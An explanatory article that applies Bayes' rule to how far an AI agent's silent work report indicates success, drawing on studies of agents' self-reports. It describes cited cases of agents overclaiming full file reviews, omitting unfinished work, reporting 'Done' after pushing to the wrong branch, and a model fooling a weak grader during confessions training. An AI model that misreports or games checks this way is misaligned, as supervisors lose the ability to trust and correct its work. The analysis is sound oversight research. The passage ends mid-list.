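# When an AI agent reports no problems: how much that says about whether the work succeeded

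## What can lie behind a report with no flagged problems

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a task, reading and editing files, running commands and looking at the results until it stops. It usually ends with a self-report, a short account of what it did and how it went. The supervisor is whoever receives that report and has to decide what to do with the work. Supervisors often want the agent to flag problems in the report, which means stating anything that failed, that it skipped, that it did by a shortcut or that it doubts. Many reports contain no flags. Such a report may be good evidence that the work succeeded or almost none, depending on the agent and the task.

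A developer might ask a coding agent to switch 15 files to a new logging function. The agent updates 14 of them correctly. In the fifteenth, it defines the function but never adds the line that calls it, so the file behaves as it did before. The agent's summary flags no problems. The logging is invented, but the rest is close to a real case. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for accounts of agents letting their users down. They paraphrase one user who later discovered that one of 15 files was not updated, "even though the agent had reported otherwise".

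The developer relies on the summary instead of checking the files mostly to save time. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they rarely watched their agents work and reviewed the results afterwards. This was fairly safe because they mostly handed over small jobs, but a long run leaves much more to review. As Mittal and colleagues point out, the user can then either rely on the agent's report or go through the trace, the raw log of every action. The trace is cumbersome because it lists events in order, and the user has to work out which of them belonged to which part of the request. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, add that other agents depend on reports too. When a job spans several sessions, the next agent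 starts from the written record, so the report becomes the "primary account" of what changed. If the record lists all 15 files as using the new function, the next agent will build on that.

After reading the summary, the developer can accept the work, check part of it or check everything. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed people who did each of these. One, whose code had to fit into a larger system, said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype that only had to survive a demo. Others opened a few files, skimmed the summary of changes, or took passing tests as proof that the code was right. Opening three of the 15 files at random gives a one-in-five chance of finding the bad one. Running the tests helps only if some test fails when the call is missing. Reading all 15 will probably reveal the problem, but it takes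 up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

### Outcome and report

A run can succeed or fail, and in either case the agent may or may not flag a failure, which gives four combinations. Yang and colleagues note that an agent can report unfinished work accurately or describe successful work wrongly.

| | The agent flags a failure | The agent flags nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The run failed | Flagged failure: 14 files updated, and the agent names the one it missed | Silent failure: 14 files updated, and no word about the fifteenth |
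| The run succeeded | False flag: all 15 files updated, but the agent warns that one is broken | Silent success: all 15 files updated, and no warning |

This table gives four rates. The *failure rate* is the share of all runs that fail. *Reporting recall* is the share of failed runs in which the agent flags the failure. The *false-flag rate* is the share of successful runs in which the agent flags a failure. The *residual failure rate* is the share of silent runs that failed.

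When an agent reports no problems, its supervisor wants to know the residual failure rate, which is the share of such runs that failed anyway. Studies more often measure something like reporting recall, the share of failed runs in which the agent flagged a problem, because they start from runs known to have failed and look at what the agent wrote. The two are easy to confuse. An agent that flags only half of its failures may still have few failures among its unflagged runs if it seldom fails. Converting one rate to the other takes a short calculation that also requires the overall failure rate and the false-flag rate.

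All of these rates depend on what counts as a failure. Here a run fails if it does not do what the supervisor asked, so handling 14 of 15 files is a failure even if the work on those 14 is flawless. Researchers define failure differently. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files and checked the log of tool calls to see whether any content from each file had reached the agent. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, used tasks such as changing a flight booking, where a program compares the final state of the database with the state the task required.

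It is not always obvious what counts as a flag either. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build up software over successive stages, 367 stages ended with a visible failure. In 321 of them, the agent said that the failure was unrelated to its work or had been there before. Such a remark tells the supervisor about the failure but also gives a reason to ignore it. Counting these remarks as flags results in a higher reporting recall than excluding them.

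Data from ordinary use is a poor guide to how many runs end as silent failures. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 real coding sessions and found many in which the agent misreported the status of its work. But they could count a problem only if the developer objected to it in the conversation, so their count misses any developer who merges the 15 files and never discovers the failure.

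### Why an agent may flag nothing

The same silent summary of the 15 files can have five different histories.

A report may flag no problems because nothing went wrong, which is what the developer hopes. In that case, the agent updated all 15 files and had nothing to flag. When a reliable agent does an easy job, this will explain most reports with no flagged problems.

The agent may also have failed without noticing. It may have seen its edit to the fifteenth file go through and moved on. Yang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent filtered a code checker's output to show only the "Checked" lines. The result was a line showing that the tool had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, and the agent reported "All clean." That line shows only that a check ran, and it can appear alongside errors. A later check found a formatting error.

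Failures of this kind seem to be common. In *FeatureArc*, agents never noticed the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one. That figure probably overstates how often agents miss errors in general, since it covers only errors that had already survived one stage, and agents will have caught the easy ones by then. Still, the agents did not behave as if they suspected anything. Claude Opus 5.5 spent 15.0% of its tool calls on testing after a failed stage and 15.3% after a passed one. Agents noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them, so they had more trouble noticing errors than fixing them.

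*Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) studied a related situation, in which agents write both programs and the checks meant to detect when those programs fail. In four of five domains, the checks missed at least half of the failures. In the fifth, the checks written by the coding agent Codex caught all eight failures, so how often checks miss failures depends a good deal on the task.

Sometimes the agent does notice a problem but leaves it out of its report. It might write in its working notes that the fifteenth file still needs the call, then not mention this in its summary. It can also leave out its doubts. In one case that Yang and colleagues reconstruct, an assessment made during the work suggested that a component of an audio player *might* not be receiving sound. In the final report, the agent stated as a fact that the component carried no audio, although nothing in the record had settled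 the question.

Even with the complete log, it is hard to tell whether an agent left a problem out of its report or didn't notice it. If the agent never opened a file, its tool records show that, so the information was available when it wrote the report, but it may still not have noticed the gap. Smyth and colleagues compare what the agent reported with what its records show, so they don't have to judge intent. That is sensible for measurement, but their results can't distinguish deliberate omission from a failure to notice.

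A simpler possibility is that nobody asked the agent about problems. If the developer's request ended with "summarise your changes", a list of changes is a proper answer, even if it leaves out a file that the agent failed to change. Smyth and colleagues' prompts did ask agents to report how they had scoped their review, so the gaps those agents left undisclosed need another explanation. A badly designed report form can have the same effect as not asking. Advani excluded two agent designs from the analysis because they wrote the status "success" every time they finished, whatever the outcome, so the field carried no information.

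A user can also question an agent after it reports success. In another case from Yang and colleagues, an agent reported that it had repaired a database's setup, but the user restarted the server and met the same errors. The agent looked again only when the user challenged its claim, and it found that its routine was discarding every database command. These cases show that the agent could sometimes find the problem with what it already had, but they can't show how often a challenge works, because Yang and colleagues selected cases in which the agent admitted the problem when challenged.

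Finally, the reporting step may have failed. Suppose the coding agent had split the 15 files among several subagents, other agents that each do part of the work and return a result. *ArcticSwarm* (2026) reports that, of 9,016 such pieces of work in a web research system, 634 ended in an error and 498 were still running when the main agent gave its final answer, together 12.6%. Most of the errors came from outside providers, not from the agents. The main agent could mention a missing result, but if it writes up only what came back, its report will omit the fifteenth file even though no one left it out on purpose.

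In a long run, an agent may also lose its record of a problem before it writes its report. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a run grows too long, software replaces the earlier part with a summary, a step engineers call compaction. In one example from *Slipstream* (2026), the summary dropped the correct candidate from a list of three, and the agent never recovered it. After compaction, the agent works from the summary, so its later behaviour gives no independent sign that anything is missing. A note about the fifteenth file could be lost in this way.

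Advani also set aside 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without writing any status. A developer waiting for a summary would notice that it was missing, but on a dashboard that displays only flags, these runs would look the same as successes.

The supervisor can't tell from a silent report alone which of these five causes is behind it. "Switched the files to the new logging function; tests pass" fits all five. To narrow them down, the developer can check the 15 files for a failure, the original request for whether anyone asked about failures, and the log for signs of a crashed subagent or a compaction. The cause also affects how to follow up. If nobody had asked about failures, a direct question may be enough, but if the agent never saw the failure, a question helps only if it sends the agent back to look.

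### Silence and success claims

A silent report flags no problem. It may also contain a *success claim*, an explicit statement that the work is done or works. A report that consists of "Here is a summary of the logging change" and some description is silent but contains no success claim. "All 15 files now use the new function" is a success claim, and in this case a false one. The Reddit user seems to have received an assurance and no warning.

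Smyth and colleagues sorted the runs in which an agent had not opened every file into admissions (the agent disclosed the gap), omissions (it did not mention the gap) and explicit overclaims (it claimed a full review). Agents failed to disclose the gap in 622 runs, and in 409 of those, about two thirds, they also claimed to have covered everything. The mix varies a lot by model. In 100 runs each, Grok-4.6 produced 54 omissions and 8 overclaims, while Claude Opus 5 produced 36 overclaims and no omissions. A supervisor who has learned to distrust one model's assurances may therefore be unprepared for another model that doesn't mention the gap.

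A supervisor can at least test a success claim. The developer can count the files that use the new function and check that there are 15. But a false claim can come with true details. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done." The agent had done all of that work, but it had pushed to a different branch from the one the user's request was about, so it had not delivered the changes.

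The file reviews show no sign that a claim of success makes a report with no flagged problems more believable. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 42.0% for agents that skipped files without mentioning it and 32.4% for agents that opened every file. The groups contain different mixes of models and tasks, so the claim itself may have little to do with the difference.

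Leaving a problem out is harder to detect than making a false claim about it, because an omission contains no statement that could be false. Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding only the absence of false claims favours omission. The summary that never mentions the fifteenth file would pass by that standard.

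## How to calculate what silence says about success

The residual failure rate, the share of silent runs that failed, is easiest to work out as a count. Suppose an agent does 1,000 jobs and fails at 300 of them. It flags half of those failures, and in 5% of the jobs it did properly, it warns of a failure anyway. (These are invented figures that keep the arithmetic simple.)

Of the 300 failed runs, the agent flags problems in 150 and reports none in the other 150. Of the 700 successful runs, it falsely flags problems in 35 and reports none in the other 665. The supervisor therefore receives 815 reports with no flagged problems, and 150 of them, or 18.4%, come from failed runs. Such a report should lower the supervisor's estimate of the chance of failure, but only from 30% to 18.4%.

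### Bayes' rule for a silent report

The same count works for any agent. Write *p* for the failure rate, *r* for reporting recall and *f* for the false-flag rate. A run fails with probability p, and the agent then stays silent with probability 1−r, so the share of all runs that are silent failures is p(1−r). In the example, that is 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15. A run succeeds with probability 1−p, and the agent then stays silent with probability 1−f, so the share of silent successes is (1−p)(1−f), or 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665. Adding the two gives the share of all runs that are silent, 0.815. The residual failure rate is the silent failures divided by that total:

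P(failure | silence) = p(1−r) / [p(1−r) + (1−p)(1−f)]

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The probability of a hypothesis given some evidence equals the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, times the prior probability of the hypothesis, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. Here the hypothesis is that the run failed, and the evidence is the silence.

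An agent's silence can be treated like a negative result on a medical test, where the condition being tested for is failure. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) applies the same rule to how safe a drug is when a trial has found no toxic effects. The calculation requires the prior probability that the drug is toxic, along with the trial's sensitivity and selectivity. Sensitivity is the chance of seeing toxic effects if the drug is toxic, which corresponds to r. Selectivity is the chance of seeing none if the drug is harmless, which corresponds to 1−f.

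With the failure rate kept at 30% and the false-flag rate at 5%, the residual failure rate depends on recall as follows.

| Reporting recall | Silent failures per 1,000 runs | All silent runs per 1,000 | Residual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 965 | 31.1% |
| 20% | 240 | 905 | 26.5% |
| 50% | 150 | 815 | 18.4% |
| 80% | 60 | 725 | 8.3% |
| 90% | 30 | 695 | 4.3% |
| 95% | 15 | 680 | 2.2% |
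| 99% | 3 | 668 | 0.45% |

An agent that flags a fifth of its failures has still failed in more than a quarter of its silent runs. Small differences in recall matter much more near the bottom of the table. An agent with 90% recall leaves almost ten times as many failures among its silent runs as one with 99% recall, because the result depends mainly on the share of failures left unflagged, 1−r, which is 10% for the first agent and 1% for the second.

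The false-flag rate has a weaker effect. If the agent with 50% recall raised false flags in 20% of its successful runs instead of 5%, the residual failure rate would rise from 18.4% to 21.1%. False flags take up the supervisor's time, but unless they are very common, they do not much change the chance that a silent run succeeded.

### When silence is evidence of success

Odds separate what the supervisor knew beforehand from what the silence adds. The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of successes, so 300 failures and 700 successes give odds of about 0.43. To get the odds among silent runs, divide the silent failures by the silent successes:

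odds of failure after silence = [p / (1−p)] × [(1−r) / (1−f)]

The first bracket is the odds of failure before anyone reads the report, and the second is the factor by which silence multiplies those odds. For an agent with 50% recall and a 5% false-flag rate, the factor is 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53, which reduces the odds from 0.43 to 0.226. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability, so 0.226/1.226 gives the same 18.4% as before.

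Statisticians call such a factor a likelihood ratio. It is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 should raise belief in the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 should lower it, and a ratio of 1 should leave it unchanged. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) applies the ratio to people who say nothing when asked a question.

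An agent's silence is evidence of success only if r is larger than f, meaning that the agent flags failed runs more often than successful ones. The factor is then below 1, but the evidence may be very weak. With r at 6% and f at 5%, silence reduces the odds of failure by about 1%.

If r equals f, the factor is 1 and silence carries no information about whether the work succeeded. The simplest case is an agent that never flags anything, so that r and f are both zero. Every report it writes is silent, so its silent runs fail at the same 30% rate as its runs overall. This was true of the agent designs that Advani excluded because they wrote "success" every time they finished. Young and colleagues give the example of Bertrand Russell's teapot, which orbits the Sun and is too small for anyone on Earth to detect. People will lack evidence of the teapot whether or not it exists, so the lack of evidence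 doesn't help them judge whether it exists. An agent can also flag problems often and still have r equal to f. If it adds "some edge cases may need review" to a quarter of its reports, regardless of how the work went, the work is just as likely to have failed when the phrase is absent as when it is present.

If r is below f, silence is evidence of failure. In the first row of the table, which is a mild case, the agent flags none of its failures and 5% of its successes. Its residual failure rate is slightly above 30% because the false flags remove some successes, but no failures, from the silent cases. With r at 5% and f at 20%, the residual rate would be 33.7%.

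An agent could warn more about good work than about bad without any bad intent. Suppose that on some tasks it runs the full test suite, fixes what it broke, and then warns that its change caused the remaining test failures, which were there before. On others it skips the tests, breaks something without noticing, and reports no problems. The careful runs would mostly succeed but include false warnings, while the careless ones would often fail without a warning. A supervisor who preferred reports without warnings would therefore be choosing the careless runs.

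A flag usually moves the odds much more than silence does. In the original example, 150 of the 185 runs the agent flags are failures (81%), and 82% of the silent runs are successes. A flag therefore raises the chance of failure from 30% to 81%, while silence raises the chance of success only from 70% to 82%, even though the two kinds of report are right about equally often. A flag multiplies the odds of failure by r/f, which is 10 here, and silence divides them by about 1.9. The effects differ because this agent seldom flags good work but often fails to flag bad work.

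Hahn and colleagues show that if a hypothesis starts at even odds, a positive result is more convincing than a negative one when selectivity is higher than sensitivity and the two add up to more than 1. Many clinical and psychological tests meet those conditions. In the terms used here, the second condition is that r exceeds f. If an agent failed half the time and had the same 50% recall and 5% false-flag rate, 91% of flagged runs would be failures, but only 66% of silent runs would be successes.

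### How much recall a supervisor needs

A supervisor who can tolerate failures in some share *t* of the silent runs can turn the formula round and find the recall that would deliver it. Set the odds after silence equal to t/(1−t) and solve for the unflagged share:

1−r = t(1−p)(1−f) / [p(1−t)]

With a failure rate of 30%, a false-flag rate of 5% and a target of 5%, this gives 1−r = 0.117, so the agent must flag 88.3% of its failures. For a target of 1%, it must flag 97.8%. The required share changes a lot with the failure rate.

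| Failure rate | Recall needed for at most 5% failures among silent runs | Recall needed for at most 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0% | 81.8% |
| 10% | 55.0% | 91.4% |
| 30% | 88.3% | 97.8% |
| 50% | 95.0% | 99.0% |

The 5.0% in the top row is correct. At a failure rate of 5%, the runs already meet the 5% target before anyone reads a report, so silence only has to avoid raising the probability of failure, which requires r to be at least f. If the failure rate is well below the target, the formula can give a negative recall, which means that any recall meets the target.

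When an agent's success rate is lower, it must report a larger share of its failures for its silence to be as reassuring. But a hard task can make an agent both more likely to fail and less able to recognise that it has failed. When that happens, recall (r) is low where the supervisor needs it to be high. The formula doesn't account for this effect of difficulty on recall, so someone who measures recall on easy jobs and uses it for hard ones will get an answer that is too optimistic.

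High recall is also hard to establish. An agent with a true recall of only 86% would flag all 20 of 20 known failed runs about one time in twenty. With a 30% failure rate, 86% recall leaves 5.9% failures among the silent runs, so even a perfect score on 20 failures is not quite enough to show that the agent meets a 5% target. A 1% target requires 97.8% recall, and ruling out a lower recall by the same standard would take more than 130 failed runs with no miss among them. Anyone who relies on silence for a 1% target should therefore ask how many failed runs were used to measure recall.

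### Low failure rates flatter silence

An agent that fails at only 5% of its jobs, with the same 50% recall and 5% false-flag rate as before, fails 500 times in 10,000 runs and is silent about 250 of those failures. It succeeds 9,500 times, and 9,025 of those runs are silent. So 250 of 9,275 silent runs failed, which is 2.7%. A supervisor who has accepted hundreds of these silent runs and found few failures among them may well conclude that the agent speaks up when something is wrong, even though it is silent about half its failures.

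But the agent reports a problem in only half of the jobs that fail. The supervisor would have been right 95% of the time by accepting every job without reading any reports, and silence only about halves the remaining 5% risk of failure. The record is good almost entirely because the agent does the work well.

An agent that fails at 30% of its jobs but flags 80% of its failures is much more candid. When it reports no problems, the odds of failure drop by a factor of almost five. But 8.3% of its silent runs failed, about three times the rate for the less candid agent. Judging the two agents' candour by how often their silent runs succeeded would therefore rank them in the wrong order.

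If the supervisor moves the first agent to harder jobs, on which it fails 30% of the time, and its reporting habits stay the same, the residual failure rate rises from 2.7% to 18.4%. The supervisor couldn't tell this from the silent reports, which would look the same as before. The failure rate in the formula should therefore be the rate for the kind of job at hand. An average over all the agent's past work will be too low for difficult jobs and too high for easy ones.

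The effect of silence can be measured in percentage points or as a likelihood ratio. Silence lowered the risk of failure by 11.6 percentage points in the hard jobs and 2.3 in the easy ones, but in both it multiplied the odds of failure by the same likelihood ratio, about 0.53. The ratio is the better measure for judging the reports themselves because it does not depend on how difficult the work was. To decide whether to accept a particular job, the supervisor needs the residual failure rate, which is the risk that remains after the agent reports no problems.

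### When recall differs between kinds of failure

A single recall figure averages over all kinds of failure, but agents may find some much easier to flag than others. A crashed command produces an error message that the agent can see, but there may be no such signal when the agent leaves out part of the request, as with the fifteenth file in the logging job.

Suppose an agent fails in 300 of 1,000 runs, and 240 of these failures are crashes and 60 are omissions. It flags 95% of the crashes and 20% of the omissions, and its false-flag rate is again 5%. It therefore flags 228 crashes and 12 omissions, or 240 of the 300 failures, so its average recall is 80%. The residual failure rate is 8.3%, as in the table above.

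| | Runs before reading the report | Silent runs | Share of all runs | Share of silent runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 240 | 12 | 24.0% | 1.7% |
| Omission | 60 | 48 | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| Success | 700 | 665 | 70.0% | 91.7% |

A silent report almost rules out a crash, but it raises the chance of an omission from 6.0% to 6.6%. The agent is silent in 80% of the runs with an omission and in only 72.5% of runs overall, so omissions make up a larger share of the silent runs than of all runs. They do become slightly rarer relative to successes, so this result is consistent with the rule about r and f. But the supervisor is worried about how many of the accepted jobs contain an omission, and a silent report gives no reassurance about that.

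Silence is even less reassuring if the failures that the agent seldom flags are also the serious ones. Suppose a crash takes one hour to fix and an omission takes ten, because someone discovers it only after others have built on the work. Before reading the report, the supervisor can expect to lose 0.84 hours per run. For silent runs, the expected loss is 0.68 hours, which is less than a fifth lower, even though the failure rate is nearly three quarters lower.

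Average recall also changes with the mix of failures, even if the agent stays the same. A supervisor might measure 80% recall on a test set with four crashes for every omission, then use the agent on work where the two are equally common. Recall on that work would be 57.5%. At the same overall failure rate of 30%, the residual failure rate would be 16.1%, about twice what the supervisor expected.

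The supervisor can apply the formula to each kind of failure separately. The chance that a silent run contains a particular kind of failure is the share of all runs with that failure, times the fraction of those runs in which the agent doesn't flag it, divided by the share of all runs that are silent. This requires knowing how often the agent flags each kind of failure, and there will be few cases from which to estimate this for the rare kinds. A rough figure for the worst kind is still more useful than a precise average across all kinds.

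### Absence of evidence and evidence of absence

Philosophers have long debated this sort of inference, which they call the "argument from ignorance". Someone argues that a claim is false because nobody has shown it to be true, or true because nobody has shown it to be false. Logic textbooks usually list this as a fallacy. In *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, Oaksford and Hahn (2004) reply that some arguments of this form are legitimate, and that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound.

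Hahn and colleagues make the same point with two examples. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is a terrible argument. "This drug is safe, because no-one has found any side effects" has much the same structure, but it may be a good argument if researchers ran proper trials. The ghost argument is weak because no test anyone has run would be likely to settle the matter, and because ghosts were improbable to begin with. "The work succeeded, because the agent reported no problems" can be as good as the drug argument or as bad as the ghost argument, and readers can't tell which from the wording alone.

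*Absence of evidence and evidence of absence* (Sober, 2009) uses likelihoods to test the popular slogan that absence of evidence isn't evidence of absence. Its main example is a fossil intermediate in form between two living species. Finding one would be evidence that the species share an ancestor, so failing to find one must be at least some evidence that they do not, but it may be very slight evidence because fossils are rare. The same asymmetry can hold for agents. If an agent flags 1% of its failures and never raises a false flag, any flag is conclusive evidence of failure, while silence reduces the odds of failure by just 1%. The slogan is therefore false if it means that silence carries no information, but it is good practical advice about an agent like this one.

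Supervisors usually reason less mathematically. They trust an agent's silence because they assume it would have mentioned a failure. This is the reasoning in the title of Goldberg's *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). *The epistemology of absence-based inference* (Pedersen and Kallestrup, 2013) sets out five conditions that Goldberg places on such reasoning: there is a source, it covers the subject reliably, enough time has passed for the news to arrive, the source has in fact been silent, and the listener is in a position to receive the news if it came.

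These conditions help identify different ways silence can mislead. If a run ends without a report, there is no source. If an agent never opens a file, its report does not cover that file. If a main agent reports before its subagents finish, it has not waited long enough. A supervisor who reads only the first line of a long report may miss a flag further down.

Pedersen and Kallestrup also agree with the philosopher Axel Gelfert that news has to spread beyond its original source, as when a global news agency relies on reporters in the field and national agencies then rely on it. In a chain of agents, some reports of failure are lost at each link. If a subagent flags 90% of its failures to the main agent, and the main agent passes on 90% of those flags, the supervisor hears of only 81% of the failures. With a 30% failure rate and a 5% false-flag rate, the second link raises the chance that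 work failed when no problem was reported from 4.3% to 7.9%.

The reasoning "I would have heard" ignores the failure rate. Suppose an agent has 80% recall, so the supervisor would have heard of most failures. If the agent fails at 80% of its jobs, then even with a false-flag rate of 5%, 46% of its silent runs are failures. The supervisor was right about the agent's candour, but a silent run still has only a 54% chance of being a success.

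People seem to grasp the general idea without calculating. Hahn and colleagues had 73 students and staff read short dialogues and rate from 0 to 10 how convinced a character should be. Arguments from a reliable source averaged 5.58 and those from an unreliable one 3.21. Positive arguments averaged slightly higher than negative ones, at 4.53 against 4.27. These results show which way people adjust, but they don't establish that anyone would arrive at 18.4% rather than, say, 5%.

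Young and colleagues tested a case closer to an agent's report, in which the source wants its audience to believe a particular answer. In their model, the source speaks if it believes that answer is true, and says nothing if it believes the answer is false and has to be accurate. They had 325 people read about a politician who ignored a question about whether a tax reform had worked. The readers took the silence as a bad sign for the reform, and more so when the politician was the finance minister, who would know, or was speaking in parliament, where lying was illegal. The model's predictions accounted for 98% of the variation in the average answers, although there were only eight averages to predict.

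The politician's silence was damning because good news was missing. An agent's silence, as the term is used here, means that it hasn't reported bad news, so the lesson from the tax reform applies to a missing *success claim* instead. If an agent usually states that its work is done but this time only describes some edits, the omission may be a sign that the work isn't done. Hahn and her co-authors study a similar effect, "damned by faint praise", in which weak positive information lowers belief. If a job reference mentions only that James is always punctual, the reader may wonder what was left out.

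The same arithmetic works for missing claims of success. Suppose an agent never flags a problem, but claims success after 90% of its successful runs and 30% of its failed ones. The lack of a flagged problem is then no evidence that a run succeeded. But if 30% of all runs fail, 12.5% of the runs with a success claim failed, compared with 75% of those without one. In the model, this difference depends on the source having some reason to be accurate. If the agent claimed success equally often whatever the outcome, both figures would be 30%.

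## How often AI agents flag their own failures

The formula requires reporting recall, but researchers rarely publish it. Many count false claims of success instead, or give the number of silent failures without the total number of failures. Some publish enough counts to calculate recall, and the results range from zero to nearly 100%.

### Files that agents never opened

Smyth and colleagues come closest to measuring recall directly. Their OverclaimBench has five file-review jobs: auditing a billing service's security, reviewing an infrastructure configuration, deciding whether a payments service is ready for release, vetting 240 mathematical proofs, and planning a software team's next stretch of work from 519 documents. Twelve models did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews. This left 1,140 runs.

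A run counts as a failure here if the agent left any file unopened. This is a lenient test, because a file counts as opened once the agent has seen a single line that appears in no other file. Agents still failed it in 774 runs (67.9%). They reported the unopened files in 152 of those runs, so reporting recall was 19.6%. In the other 622, they didn't mention the unopened files, and in 409 of these they falsely claimed full coverage.

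The agent's report contained an admission in 152 runs. In the other 988, the agent had opened every file in 366, or 37.0%, compared with 32.1% of all runs. A report with no admission therefore raises the chance of full coverage by about five percentage points, but the review is still more likely to be incomplete than complete.

| Model | Opened every file, all runs | Reporting recall | Opened every file, runs with no admission |
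|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41.0% | 52.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 24.5% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 5.1% | 42.3% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24.4% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 3.8% | 22.7% |
| All 12 models | 32.1% | 19.6% | 37.0% |

Claude Opus 5 had the highest recall of the twelve models. When it reported no problems, the chance of full coverage rose from 39% to 52%. GPT-5.6-luna had the lowest recall, and a run in which it reported no problems was hardly more likely to be complete than its average run. As with the invented agents earlier, the last column doesn't rank the models by candour. Grok-4.6 admitted its gaps nearly five times as often as GPT-5.6-sol, but its silent runs were only about half as likely to be complete.

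Some of the reports that mentioned no problems were false. Claude Sonnet 5 opened only one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read them all in full. Other reports contained no false statements. In a release check, GPT-5.6-terra accurately reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it never opened 85 of them, and compiling a file doesn't show the agent what is in it. Claude Opus 5 showed that an honest report was possible. It read 74 of the proofs line by line and described 113 unread ones as "the main gap in what I'm telling you".

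The 37.0% figure is correct only if agents never admitted a gap that wasn't there. Smyth and colleagues sent only the incomplete runs to the language model that sorted the reports, so they have no count of false admissions. If 5% of the complete runs had contained one, the figure would be 35.9%, and if 19.6% had, a report that admitted no gap would be no evidence of whether the run was complete. The sorting seems fairly dependable. When the same model classified each incomplete run eight times, all eight results matched for 91.1% of them, and most of the disagreements were about whether a report was an omission or a false claim, which doesn't affect this calculation.

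The purpose of opening every file is to find and report problems, and each set of files held between one and four planted defects. Over all runs, the agents had 3,420 chances to report a defect and missed 49.8% of them. They missed 45.4% in runs where they didn't admit to incomplete coverage and 76.8% in runs where they did. Silence about coverage is therefore only slightly reassuring about defects too, while an admission is a much stronger signal that the agent missed some.

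Agents also missed defects in files they had read. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off. When the model approved the proof, it restated the faulty step correctly, as if the file had contained the correct version. Judging by its report, such an agent never saw a problem, so it had nothing to flag.

In a further experiment, six of the models did the same five jobs both alone and with a requirement to share the work among subagents. With subagents, they opened every file in 67.5% of runs, up from 43.0% alone. But when they left a file unopened, they admitted it only 6.2% of the time, down from 19.3%. Among runs with no admission, 52% left a file unopened when agents worked alone, compared with 31% when they used subagents. Almost all of that improvement came from opening every file more often. With subagents, the lack of an admission raised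 the chance that every file had been opened only from 67.5% to 68.9%.

These rates describe long and tedious reading jobs. Smyth and colleagues made the sets of files large because agents did not reliably misreport smaller ones, and they warn against applying the results to agents' work in general. They also developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made its results look worse than they should. The totals combine five jobs, and the rates varied widely between them, so an agent with 20% recall overall could have much higher or lower recall on any one job.

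### Confessions

A developer can train a model to report its own failures. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early attempt to do this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering, the model receives a further instruction to write a "confession", a separate report on that answer. The confession lists every requirement the answer should have met, including those the user only implied. It then assesses whether the answer met each one, and ends with any doubts or judgement calls.

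Training pushes models to increase a score called a reward. Usually one score covers everything, so a model may raise it by looking successful when it isn't. OpenAI scored the confession separately and only for honesty, and that score never affected the reward for the answer. A model that cheated could therefore keep any reward it had gained by cheating and get more by admitting it.

In one example, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model couldn't easily count the words, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the number was right. In its confession it marked the requirement as not met.

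OpenAI tested the model on several sets of tasks and reported that the probability of a "false negative", in which the model did not comply and did not confess, averaged 4.4%. This is the share of *all* answers that were unconfessed failures, or p(1−r) in the formula, not of failures alone. Dividing it by the failure rate gives the share of failures that the model did not confess. If the model failed in 20% of its answers, 4.4% overall means that it did not confess 22% of its failures.

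| Failure rate on the tests | Failures not confessed | Reporting recall | Residual failure rate, with 5% false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 56% | 4.9% |
| 20% | 22% | 78% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 8.8% | 91.2% | 8.5% |
| 80% | 5.5% | 94.5% | 18.8% |

The same 4.4% could come from a model that confesses to barely half of its failures or from one that confesses to nearly all of them, depending on how often it fails, and OpenAI doesn't report that rate. OpenAI does report the share of failures confessed in one experiment, which used sentence lengths like those in the letter. There, the model ended up confessing in nearly 100% of the cases in which it had not complied. The AI that scored the answers was bad at counting words, and the model learned to fool it more and more often. But the model also learned to admit this in its confessions, which the same AI scored.

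Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that telling the truth was the easier way to earn the reward. A model that has cheated on a hard task can prove it by pointing to the cheat, and a weak judge can check that specific admission even if it could never have found the problem alone. This is a reasonable explanation for failures the model knows about, but it doesn't apply to failures the model hasn't noticed.

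That limitation matters because OpenAI designed its tests to induce misbehaviour such as cheating or breaking instructions. When the model failed to confess, OpenAI found that the cause was almost always ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't detected. This is good news about the model's honesty. But ordinary work probably involves a larger share of unnoticed mistakes, like the missing call in the fifteenth file, and a smaller share of deliberate cheating. If so, recall will be lower in ordinary use than on OpenAI's tests, even if the model is just as honest.

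What counts as a confession matters too. Barak and colleagues sorted confessions into five groups, according to whether the model

- said that the bad behaviour had made it miss a requirement,
- mentioned the behaviour elsewhere in the confession,
- said it was unsure,
- did not bring it up, or
- denied it.

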